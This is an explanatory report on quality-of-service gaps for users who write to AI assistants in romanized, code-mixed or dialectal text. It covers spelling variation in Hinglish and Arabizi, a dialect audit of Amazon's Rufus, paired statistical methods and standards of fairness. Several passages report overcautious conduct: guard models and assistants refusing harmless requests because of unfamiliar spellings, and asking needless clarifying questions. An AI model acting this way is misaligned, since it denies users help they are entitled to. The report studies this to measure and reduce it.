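# Quality of service for people who write to AI assistants in romanized, code-mixed or nonstandard text

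## Romanized, code-mixed and nonstandard writing, and what unequal service means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue, and so answer, what a user types. Researchers mostly test these models on standard written text, but many users write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, mix two languages in one sentence, use a dialect, or spell by ear. If an assistant understands these users less well or refuses them more often, it gives them worse service than it gives other people with the same request.

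*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a test set of mixed Indian-language instructions, gives a bank customer's question about getting a loan as a Hindi-English bilingual might type it. That version is in the last row of the table, below three other ways of asking the question.

| Form | The request | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| English | What do I have to do to get this loan? | |
| Hindi in Devanagari, its conventional script | यह क़र्ज़ लेने के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? | this loan taking for, to-me what to-do will-be-necessary |
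| Romanized Hindi | Yeh karz lene ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? | the same Hindi words in Latin letters |
| Hinglish | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? | this *loan* for, to-me what to-do will-be-necessary |

The romanized line contains no English. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), which is written in Latin letters but has Hindi vocabulary, grammar and degree of politeness. The Hinglish line contains one English word in a Hindi sentence. Linguists call Hindi the matrix language here, because it supplies the word order and grammar, and English the embedded language.

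Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when it is conventionally written in another script. Scholars use fixed schemes that pair each letter of the original script with one Latin character, but ordinary users follow no scheme. Code-mixing means combining languages within a sentence or message. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for blending inside a clause, but notes that many writers use the terms interchangeably. Here, "code-mixed" covers any message that combines languages.

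*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) defines a dialect as a form of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation that speakers of the language's other dialects can still understand. African American English, Indian English and Singaporean English are all dialects of English. Pronunciation can also show up in writing, as when a speaker of African American English types "iont" for "I don't". The writer is recording how the words sound, whereas a misspelling such as "recieve" departs from a standard spelling. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, so "krna" for "karna" ("to do") is less common but hardly wrong.

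A single message can be romanized, code-mixed and nonstandard at once. Suppose a user in Cairo types "3ayez a3mel reset lel pasword", meaning "I want to reset the password". This is Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters with digits for some sounds. It includes the English words "reset" and "password", the second misspelled as "pasword". It also uses the Egyptian "3ayez" for "I want", where Standard Arabic has "urid".

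Romanization, code-mixing and nonstandard spelling are seldom easy to separate in real messages. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question that a pregnant woman or caregiver sent to an Indian health service: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what one should and should not do in the eighth month. "Month" is English. The writer spells the Hindi word for "what" first as "kya" and then as "ky". "Ni" stands for "nahi" ("not"), but the text doesn't show whether that spelling reflects a local pronunciation or just saves keystrokes.

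### Why one word has many spellings

The Hindi for "not", नहीं, ends in a long nasal vowel, and English spelling has no letter for one. Some people add an n and type "nahin". Others leave out the nasal and type "nahi" or "nahee", or shorten the word to "nai" or "ni". Each is a reasonable guess at the sound. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives four attested spellings of a word that means "complete" in both Hindi and Urdu: sampoorn, samporan, sampuran and sumpoorn. The paper's word lists cover eleven South Asian languages and have an average of 2.8 romanized spellings per word, ranging from 1.7 to 4.2 depending on the language.

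Each spelling choice in a romanized sentence multiplies the number of ways to type it. *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on a program that writes Hindi song lyrics, gives the example "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary"). The writer can end the first word with an h or not, begin the second with j or z, write its vowels as u or oo and as i or ee, and make two more such choices in "hai". These six two-way choices give 2⁶ = 64 ways to type three words. Casual typing adds more. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) describes writers who drop most of the vowels, keeping just enough consonants for a reader to guess the word, and others who stretch a word out for emphasis. Some spellings are also English words, such as "main", which is Hindi for "I".

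Arabizi spelling is just as loose, and it also uses digits. People chose several of the digits because they look like Arabic letters, such as 3 for ع, which it resembles in mirror image, and 7 for ح. Both letters are throat consonants that English lacks. "My love" can be 7abibi, 7bibi, 7bbi or 7abebe. Spelling also differs by country. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, asked speakers to transliterate everyday words, and most of their Algerian and Moroccan participants wrote the word for "thin" as r9i9, while most Lebanese participants wrote r2i2. The digit 8 stands for a gh sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and for a plain h in Algeria and Morocco. Some words are ambiguous even to a fluent reader, such as "matar", which can mean "rain" or "airport".

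Arabizi spelling varies, but it follows patterns. An earlier count, which Keleg and colleagues cite, found 69 spellings of "inshallah" ("God willing") in a collection of Algerian comments. But in their own list of 210 words, with about 21 transliterations for each, the average number of different spellings per word ranged from 3.8 (Lebanon) to 6.6 (Algeria), and one spelling often dominated. For example, 18 of 29 Tunisian transliterations of the word for "old" were "9dim", so a model trained on enough Tunisian Arabizi would have a pattern to learn.

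### Why people write this way, and how many do

Arabizi began as a workaround for early mobile phones, which handled Arabic script badly or not at all. Arabic keyboards are now widely available, but people still use Arabizi. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in the summer of 2025, and 91 of them explained their views in their own words. Thirteen said that Latin letters are faster to type. Eleven liked not having to change keyboards when they mix in another language, and ten thought Arabizi suited informal texting. Eight pointed out that some Arabs, such as those who grew up abroad, cannot read Arabic script. Three said they used Arabizi out of habit and felt some guilt about it. Others disapproved of it, and 15 worried about its effect on Arabic or Arab identity.

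The reasons in India look similar. Das and colleagues mention typing by sound on smartphones and convenience in conversation. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) also judged Hindi-English text more natural in Latin letters, because that is how people write it to one another. So even a user with a good Devanagari keyboard may choose not to use it.

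How many people romanize their writing is not well known, although papers often call the practice dominant. The best count comes from Khullar and colleagues, who worked with a nonprofit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care over WhatsApp. They sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 (82%) were in Latin letters, as were 383 of the 523 Telugu messages (73%). The share was 64% for Punjabi, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi. Over the whole sample, including English, it was 56%, but that figure depends on how many messages the researchers took from each language, so the shares within each language are the better guide. All these figures come from one health service, whose users are mostly mothers, pregnant women and caregivers and may not type as a software engineer in Bangalore does.

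Outside India, the use of romanized writing varies by country. In the Arabizi survey, ten of roughly 33 Egyptians had given up Arabizi and eight had never used it. In Algeria, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, at most one respondent per country had stopped, although in all five countries more people reported using it less than reported using it more. Keleg and colleagues recruited through social media and research mailing lists, so researchers and students make up a large share of the respondents. They also cite another study that found Arabizi widespread among Egyptians aged 17 to 23. They asked about texting in general and did not measure how much Arabizi people type to AI assistants.

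People who speak several languages don't always mix them. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Most people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). The students changed language between messages but rarely within one. English dominated throughout. Spanish and the creole together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of those about local food and culture.

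### Unequal service

A quality-of-service gap is a difference in how well a system serves people who ask for the same thing in different ways. If Hinglish users ask harder questions than English users, they will get worse answers even from an even-handed assistant. Researchers therefore prefer to compare paired prompts, which are two versions of one request with the same meaning but different written forms.

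*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review that sorts the harms described in computing research, separates such gaps from representational harms, in which a system repeats or strengthens demeaning beliefs about a social group. A gap in service can occur without a representational harm. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) describes how a radio presenter in Derby, England, rang the city council's AI assistant on air and used the Derbyshire words "mardy" (complaining) and "duck" (dear). The assistant struggled to understand her, but it expressed no view of people from Derbyshire.

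*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on representational harm. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, made a standard German version of each, and showed ten models the two versions as the work of two writers. They then asked the models to choose, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. The content was the same, so the writers differed only in dialect. All ten models leaned towards the stereotype, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, consistently gave the dialect writer the job that needs less schooling. The harm here lies in what the models associate with a way of writing, rather than in a failure to help a user.

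The two can occur together, and a gap can lead to other kinds of harm. If the bank's assistant misreads the Hinglish question and lists the wrong documents, the customer may lose the loan.

Unequal service can take several forms besides wrong answers. The assistant may ask the user to clarify a clear question. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more likely to judge a health message too vague when it was romanized, including the eighth-month question. The assistant may also refuse a harmless request because an unfamiliar spelling resembles something forbidden, or miss danger by treating a report of heavy bleeding as a routine query. Or it may give a correct answer in the wrong language or script. When Sharma and colleagues told four models to write romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, some of the replies were in English or switched to the native script. Someone who speaks Kannada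 but reads only Latin letters can't read a correct answer in Kannada script, yet a score that checked only its facts would count it as a success.

The remaining harm is the extra effort users have to make, which the 2022 review treats as a separate harm called "increased labor". It quotes people who changed the way they talk so that voice software would understand them. According to earlier work that Bush and colleagues review, multilingual users of conversational systems more generally avoided languages they did not expect the system to handle and adapted their speech after it had failed them. This makes the gap in service easy to underestimate, because a customer who has learned to put the loan question into laborious English appears in the company's records as an English speaker who got a good answer.

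### How an assistant is built

Several components help turn the loan question into an answer, and each can treat the four versions differently. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that the model reads. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, chosen by how often strings occur in a large body of text, so a common word may be one token while a rare spelling is split into several. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. It learns poorly whatever is scarce in that text.

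A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the name, then continued with stray facts about governors and senators, as a web page might. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies and collect judgments about which of two replies is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. If the people or programs that made the judgments saw little Hinglish, the reward model has little basis for scoring it.

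Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks messages for harmful content. Some guards check only the user's request, before the assistant replies. Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), checks both requests and replies and labels them safe, controversial or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another guard model, describes a trade-off between blocking harmless users, which happens when a guard relies too much on keywords, and letting harmful requests through, which happens when it is permissive. The paper also warns that if a language or script appears in training data mainly as a disguise for attacks, a guard can learn to treat the script itself as a sign of danger.

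## How to measure whether two ways of writing get equal service

In June 2025, Harvey and colleagues at Cornell University published an audit of whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, served people equally well in different English dialects. Their method involves only sending messages and reading the replies, so an auditor could use it for Hinglish or Arabizi without the company's help.

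### The Rufus audit

The audit has five steps, and the first is to choose an assistant and a way to reach it. Harvey and colleagues chose Rufus because tens of millions of Americans could use it, and because Amazon had built it on its own model, so earlier tests of models such as GPT-4 were of little use for judging it. They typed their questions into the mobile app by hand, which was slow but tested the whole product, including its search of Amazon's catalog and customer reviews.

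The second step is to collect realistic prompts. The researchers took 30 questions from lists Amazon had published of suggested questions for Rufus and questions shoppers had asked it. Most are general, such as "What to consider when buying headphones?" Six are about a particular product, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. For these, the researchers searched for the type of product and picked one at random from the first page of results.

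Next, the auditor rewrites the prompts. The researchers used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, to turn each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also kept the standard American English original. They made each version less formal in stages, first putting it in lowercase, then removing the punctuation, then adding typos such as doubled or swapped letters. Thirty questions in six dialects at four levels of formality make 720 prompts.

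The fourth step is to send the prompts and collect the replies. The researchers opened a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after every question, so that one question could not affect the next. Rufus consistently gave the same reply to a repeated prompt, so they sent each prompt only once.

Finally, the auditor scores the replies. Harvey and colleagues counted a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it had no access to some information, and as incorrect if it got a fact wrong. For example, when a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus explained that Olde TVs are known for their vintage look. A reply to a product question counted as correct only if it pointed to relevant text on the product's page. Other assistants would need other measures, because refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping assistant but may be right for a tutoring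 program if it leads the student to work out the answer.

Prompts in Indian and Singaporean English got significantly more unsure replies and more incorrect ones than prompts in standard American English, and prompts in African American English got significantly more incorrect ones (p < 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if dialect didn't matter). Typos widened the gaps, and both kinds of failure were most common when a prompt combined one of these other dialects with typos. Prompts in Singaporean English with typos got significantly more incorrect replies than prompts in standard American English with typos.

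Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out "is" and "are", which linguists call the zero copula, and this caused many of Rufus's failures. Rufus failed on 25 of 36 questions (69%) about a particular product when the verb was missing, compared with 6 of 108 (6%) when it was included. In the failures without the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering the question. For example, it responded to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to different jackets.

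These numbers come from only six product questions, each written in 24 versions. That makes 144 prompts, the sum of 108 and 36, so the 36 prompts without a verb are variations on at most six questions. The jacket example also adds "this here" to the original. A cleaner test would delete "is" from a few hundred ordinary questions and change nothing else. Still, the difference is very large, and Amazon could act on it, because training a model to handle a missing "is" is a much smaller task than making it fair to dialects in general.

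Some auditors can't type hundreds of questions by hand, so Harvey and colleagues also tested a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, then sent it 1,620 prompts automatically. The copy had no product data, so they could score only how often it was unsure. It showed a similar pattern across dialects, and on identical prompts it agreed with the real Rufus more than 90% of the time. Chance could explain much of that agreement, because two systems that were each unsure about a random 5% of prompts would agree on about 90% of them.

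The audit's percentages describe an earlier version of the product. According to Amazon, Rufus became Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026, and the service now sends queries to a mix of models that includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports Amazon's count of more than 400 million users in a year. The current system may do better or worse than the audited one, and anyone with the app could check by running the questions again.

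### Calculating the gap

Suppose an auditor sends an assistant 1,000 requests twice, once in Devanagari and once in romanized Hindi, and marks each reply right or wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| | Romanized: right | Romanized: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Native script: right** | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| **Native script: wrong** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Total** | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The assistant gets 80% of 1,000 requests right in native script and 74% of the same requests right in romanized text, a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 140 requests that it got right in only one version. Of these, it got 100 right only in native script and 40 right only in romanized text, and (100 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.06. The 700 requests that it got right both times and the 160 that it got wrong both times don't affect the gap.

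To see how precise this figure is, we can score each request +1 if only the native-script version succeeded, −1 if only the romanized version did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.06, and the average squared score is 0.14 because 140 of the 1,000 requests score +1 or −1. The variance is therefore 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364, and the standard error of the average is √(0.1364 / 1,000), or about 0.0117. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, each way, so it runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 points.

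Pairing makes this interval narrower. If the auditor had sent 1,000 requests in Devanagari and a different 1,000 in romanized Hindi, and found the same two accuracies, the interval would run from about 2.3 to 9.7 points. Some of the difference might then come from one set of requests being harder. A paired design compares two written forms of the same request, so the request's difficulty cancels out. For this reason *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question when comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to two written forms.

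The auditor can also ask whether the gap might be luck. If script made no difference, each of the 140 requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 70 each way. The usual check is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 and which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) prefers to a comparison of two overall percentages. Call the two counts b and c. The version of the test in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

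χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|100 − 40| − 1)² / 140 = 59² / 140 ≈ 24.9.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of at least 24.9 would arise by chance less than once in a million times. When b and c are small, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, does this.

The 6-point gap is a net difference of 60 requests, but 140 people would have got a different result by writing the other way, and 40 of them would have done better in romanized text. The gap would also be 6 points if 60 requests did better in one form and none in the other, or if 200 did better in one and 140 in the other. An auditor should therefore report the count in each direction as well as the difference. The share of requests whose outcome changes, sometimes called the flip rate, is especially important for medical messages,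 which are discussed in a later section.

Script may not have caused all 140 changes. Many assistants choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same message correctly once and wrongly the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under conditions where no real difference exists. Here, the auditor would send the Devanagari version twice. If 50 of the 1,000 results changed, chance would probably explain a good part of the 140. It would explain less of the 6-point gap, because random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out. The auditor can also ask each question several times and average the results. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller than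 an ordinary comparison can.

A romanized request can be spelled in many ways. An auditor who types 100 requests in ten spellings each has 1,000 prompts but only 100 requests, so the formula above would make the result look too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles the same problem with paraphrases by resampling whole questions. A computer repeatedly draws questions at random, each with all its versions, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results gives the interval.

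A statistically nonsignificant difference does not show that service is equal. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares two models on German questions and reports a gap of 14.3 points in one condition, but with so few questions that McNemar's test gave p = 0.39. To show equality, an auditor has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. If the way a request is written changes the outcome for 14% of requests, the auditor needs about 1,350 requests just to get an interval that extends 2 points each way.

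### Whether the two versions are the same request

For these calculations to be valid, the two versions must differ only in how they are written. Harvey and colleagues found that a set of paired tweets used in earlier research on dialect bias did not meet this condition. It pairs tweets that researchers had classified as African American English with crowdworkers' "translations" into standard American English. The workers' instructions were to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, so the translations were also more formal. In one of them, "Makin $$$" became "making money".

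The workers were supposed to keep most swear words, but more than 10% of the time the original contained more swearing than its translation. Language models tend to answer abusive text with abusive text, so a harsh response to the original might be a response to the swearing. The researchers suggest comparing the original tweets with ordinary tweets by people who don't write African American English, which would be about as casual. That would fix the difference in formality, but the tweets would no longer be paired.

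Hinglish raises the same problem. Someone who rewrites the bank customer's loan question in Devanagari has to either spell "loan" in Devanagari letters or replace it with a Hindi word such as "karz". If the word changes as well as the script, the auditor can't tell which change caused a difference in the answers.

Multi-VALUE avoids some of these problems but has others. The program always applies a dialect's obligatory features, and it applies most others with a probability of 60% and rare ones with a probability of 30%. It can only use features that linguists have recorded, which number 76 for Appalachian English and 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian English prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. The lack of a significant gap for Chicano English is therefore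 weak evidence of equal service. The program also leaves vocabulary unchanged, altering only grammar and some spellings that reflect pronunciation.

The result for Singaporean English most needs confirming with real Singaporean writers, because it showed the most consistent gaps and was the only one of the five dialects in which native speakers had not checked the program's output. Harvey and colleagues would prefer prompts from real speakers in any case. They warn against asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because models exaggerate it. They also say that machine-made prompts can show bias against a kind of text but not against the people who write it.

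Researchers often make romanized test data by machine too, and the result is tidier than real typing. Benton and colleagues describe a widely available tool that spells a word the same way every time. A program trained on this tool's output to identify the Indian language of a text was right 96.0% of the time on text romanized by the same tool, but only 80.4% of the time on text romanized by people. The drop shows that a test set made with one tool can give a much too favorable result. It doesn't measure how much harder real spelling would be for an assistant, because part of it comes from training the program on that tool's output. A simple improvement is to draw each word's spelling from several plausible ones. In one sentence, the methods Benton and colleagues tried spelled the Hindi word for "last" as pichhale, pichale, pichle and pichhle.

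If the test starts from English, the model must translate as well as romanize. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) found that a model invented more content and left more English in place when it went straight from English to romanized text than when it translated into native script first and then romanized the result. In an audit, invented content would turn the two versions of a request into different requests.

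People can romanize the sentences themselves. For *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), native speakers romanized 10,000 sentences in each language, told only to write as they normally would in Latin letters. The spelling is therefore natural, but the sentences come from Wikipedia, and few people write to an assistant in that style.

Whatever method the auditor uses, people should check a sample of the pairs. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) studied prompts altered to contain typos or to resemble the English of second-language writers. Annotators compared 45 prompts with their altered versions and judged whether the meaning and key information had survived, whether the text was readable, and whether the typos looked realistic. Such checks matter because tidy romanization probably makes the gap look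 too small, whereas garbled romanization makes it look too large.

Messages collected from users avoid artificial spelling, but the same message is rarely available in both scripts. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, in either script. If 70% of native-script questions are easy but only 40% of romanized ones are, the assistant will be right 81% of the time for the first group and 72% for the second, a 9-point gap with no difference in treatment. If the romanized questions were easier, the same effect could hide a real gap. A good compromise is to collect real romanized messages and ask speakers to rewrite them in native script, which keeps the natural typing and provides each message in both scripts.

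### Who marks the replies

Checking thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so researchers often use software or another AI model to score them. Sharma and colleagues show that automatic scoring can go badly wrong with romanized text. They used a program that scores how close a text is in meaning to the English original. When one model, Qwen3.5-35B, returned the English unchanged instead of romanized Telugu, the copies got a perfect score of 1.000, while its actual romanized Telugu averaged 0.67.

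An AI judge also did poorly. Across the 72 replies that people rated, its scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one reply 10.4, while a native speaker gave it 3. Each language had only one human rater. The researchers also deliberately included many suspected failures, so the disagreement on ordinary replies may be smaller.

Other research suggests that the problem is common in languages with little training data. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges agreed moderately with the speakers about grammar, but their scores for the quality of the Bashkir did not correlate significantly with the speakers' scores. The judges' average scores for different models also covered a narrower range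 (1.89 to 2.89) than the speakers' (1.16 to 3.82), so relying on such judges can make a large gap look small.

Researchers often don't check AI judges in the languages where the judges are least proven. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual work. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but in some cases only in a language where judges were already known to work well, such as English. Eight made no such comparison. The review also cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' agreement averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In another study it cites, GPT-4 tended to score too generously, especially in languages with less data and in non-Latin scripts. This bias could make native-script answers look better than they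 are and so exaggerate the gap between native-script and romanized text.

*IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of machine-generated conversations in Indian languages, used a statistical score to measure the fluency of the native-script versions. It could not use that score for romanized text, because the spelling varies too much, so it relied on two AI judges instead. The judges rated 9,000 conversations and found the two scripts comparable in quality. That may be true, or the judges may have been unable to tell good romanized text from bad.

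Even occasional errors by the judge can hide a gap. In the example of 1,000 requests, the assistant got 260 romanized requests wrong. If the judge marked a quarter of those as right but made no mistakes in Devanagari, romanized accuracy would appear to be 80.5%, and the 6-point gap would disappear. Auditors can reduce this risk by using questions with fixed answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. For open-ended replies, native speakers should score a sample in each written form to check whether the judge is equally reliable in both.

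### Choosing the comparison

The size of the gap also depends on what the auditor compares romanized text with. Suppose the assistant in the example gets 90% of the same requests right in English. Romanized Hindi is then 16 points behind English but only 6 points behind Devanagari. The other 10 points are due to the language rather than the script.

It is useful to compare romanized Hindi both with Hindi in native script and with English. A developer who wants to know whether romanization causes trouble should compare it with native script. A regulator who wants to know whether Hindi speakers get the same service as English speakers should compare it with English. Comparing only with native script can make a bad assistant look fair, because an assistant that gets half of all Hindi requests wrong in both scripts shows no gap. That comparison is also less informative about users who would never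 type in native script. Comparing only with English can lead a developer to blame spelling for weaknesses that affect all Hindi users.

For dialects, even the choice of a "standard" is disputed. Harvey and colleagues note that many linguists regard standard American English as a constructed form used in schools and offices rather than a natural variety. It is a convenient reference point, but matching it shouldn't define good service. The simplest safeguard is to publish accuracy for every written form so readers can make their own comparisons.

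### What should count as equal service

Measuring differences in service does not settle which of them are unfair. The most obvious standard is equal accuracy. Harvey and colleagues adopt a similar standard, that chatbots should reply equally well to text with the same meaning in different dialects. To see the main objection, suppose the developer of the Hindi assistant can replace it with one of two new versions.

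| Version | Native script | Romanized | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| A | 73% | 73% | None |
| B | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

Version A serves everyone worse than the current assistant and version B serves everyone better, but judging by the gap alone would rank A best and B worst. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this problem levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They were writing mainly about systems that sort people into categories, such as cancer screening programs. A method that equalizes error rates in such a system may do so partly by making it worse for the group it had served better. They argue that this happens because researchers measure fairness only as a difference between groups and so have no way to count the loss.

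Supporters of equality can reply that they value other things too, so they can still choose version B, perhaps with a rule that no group may end up worse off than before. They can also point out that the gap in version B sometimes does harm. If two people use the assistant to apply for the same job, the one who gets better help has an advantage, and the other may miss out on the job even though the assistant now helps both more than it used to.

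A different standard is whether everyone gets good enough service. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum levels of performance for every group, which they call "levelling up". If the minimum is 80%, only version B passes. This resembles sufficientarianism, the view in political philosophy that what matters is whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount.

It is hard to decide how high a minimum accuracy should be. An 80% minimum might do for film recommendations but would be far too low for advice about medicines, so a developer can set different minimums for different uses. A minimum also allows any gap above it. An assistant that was right 99% of the time in English and 80% in romanized Hindi would meet an 80% minimum, so a developer can limit the gap as well.

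Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires teams to document, for each measure of quality, any minimum level they set for all groups and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Teams must also tell customers where a system may fall short. But the standard lets each team choose the numbers and refers to demographic groups, so a team could follow it without testing romanized Hindi.

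The Microsoft standard also lets teams list "justifiable factors" that explain a remaining gap, such as background noise in speech recognition. Irregular spelling fits that list poorly, because noise is an accident of the recording, whereas most Hindi speakers who wrote to the maternal health service described earlier used romanized spelling.

The first two standards treat all errors alike. Suppose an assistant gets 200 out of 1,000 health questions wrong in each script. In native script, 10 of the errors are missed emergencies and 190 are minor. In romanized text, 40 are missed emergencies and 160 are minor. Accuracy is 80% in both, but few people would call the service equal. A third standard weights errors by the harm they do. If a missed emergency counts as much as 50 minor errors, the total harm is 690 in native script and 2,160 in romanized text, about three times as much. The weights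 must also cover overcautious errors, such as refusing harmless requests.

Plain accuracy also uses weights, since it counts every error as equally bad, so critics who call the chosen weights arbitrary could say the same of it. A company could still choose weights that suit it, but an auditor can test whether different weights change the conclusion. In this example, romanized users get worse service whenever a missed emergency counts for more than a minor error, and only the size of the difference changes. A harder problem is that serious errors are rare, so measuring them well takes a great many test messages or a set chosen to include emergencies.

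A fourth standard is how much work users have to do. An assistant could give correct answers equally often in both scripts but make romanized users rephrase their questions twice as often. Harvey and colleagues suggest the number of turns in a conversation as one possible measure. But if an Arabizi message contains an ambiguous word such as "matar", asking what the user means may be the right thing to do. An auditor can allow for this by asking fluent readers which messages are ambiguous and counting only the unnecessary questions. The auditor also has to count it as a failure when a user gives up. Otherwise, an assistant could look efficient because its most frustrated users leave early.

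The most common objection to all these standards is that users can switch to English. On this view, a person who can write good English but prefers Hinglish has made a choice, and a slightly worse answer is an acceptable result. The objection has some force when switching is easy, because a bilingual programmer who loses a few seconds retyping a question is not harmed much.

Many users can't switch so easily. Some write little English, and others can't write it well enough to describe a symptom or a legal problem precisely. Switching also works only if the user knows that something has gone wrong. A shopper who sees links to the wrong jackets can try again, but someone who gets a fluent, confident and wrong answer about a loan has no reason to. An auditor can test the objection by asking the same people to write their requests both ways, then recording how long each version takes, how often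 the English version leaves out something important, and how often the writers notice a wrong answer.

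## Accuracy on everyday tasks in Hinglish, Arabizi and other mixed writing

Researchers were building tests for mixed-language text before AI assistants existed. Two of the best known, LinCE and GLUECoS, date from 2020. Their tasks include identifying the language of each word, labeling its part of speech, finding the names of people and places, and deciding whether a text is positive or negative (Singh, 2026, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*). A program could do all of these well and still be unable to tell the bank customer how to get a loan. Later tests are closer to what people ask of an assistant. *CodeMixBench* (2025), for example, contains programming requests in Hinglish, in mixed Spanish and English, and in English mixed with Chinese typed in Latin letters.

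### Measuring how mixed a text is

To describe a test, researchers need a number for how mixed its text is. The usual one is the Code-Mixing Index. A person or a program first labels the language of each word. If a text has n words, of which u belong to no particular language (such as names and numbers) and m belong to its most common language, the index is

CMI = 100 × (1 − m / (n − u)).

"Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" has eight words. Seven are Hindi, one is English and none is neutral, so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/8) = 12.5. The index is 0 for a text in one language and at most 50 for a text in two languages, when it has equal numbers of words from each.

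The index ignores script, so romanized Hindi with no English in it scores 0, just like Hindi in Devanagari. It also gives a Hindi sentence with one English word the same score as an equally long English sentence with one Hindi word, though the second would probably be much easier for a model trained mostly on English. People can also disagree about which language a word belongs to. One sentence in Das and colleagues' test set contains the words "yeh the three U2 pilots", where "the" could be the English article or the Hindi word for "were".

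Das and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the share of English words they replaced with Indian-language ones, not counting words that had to stay as they were. In their results, "more mixed" therefore means "less English". The loan question scores about 0.9 on their measure because nine of the ten words in "What do I have to do to get this loan?" were replaced with Hindi. A sentence entirely in Hindi would score 0 on the usual index and 1 on theirs.

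### Seven tasks in four Indian languages

Das and colleagues published their test set, Indi-RomCoM, in June 2026. It covers seven tasks:

- solving grade-school math problems
- completing word analogies
- breaking a question into smaller ones
- judging whether two sentences mean the same thing
- judging whether one statement follows from another
- classifying product reviews as positive, neutral or negative
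- spotting toxic text

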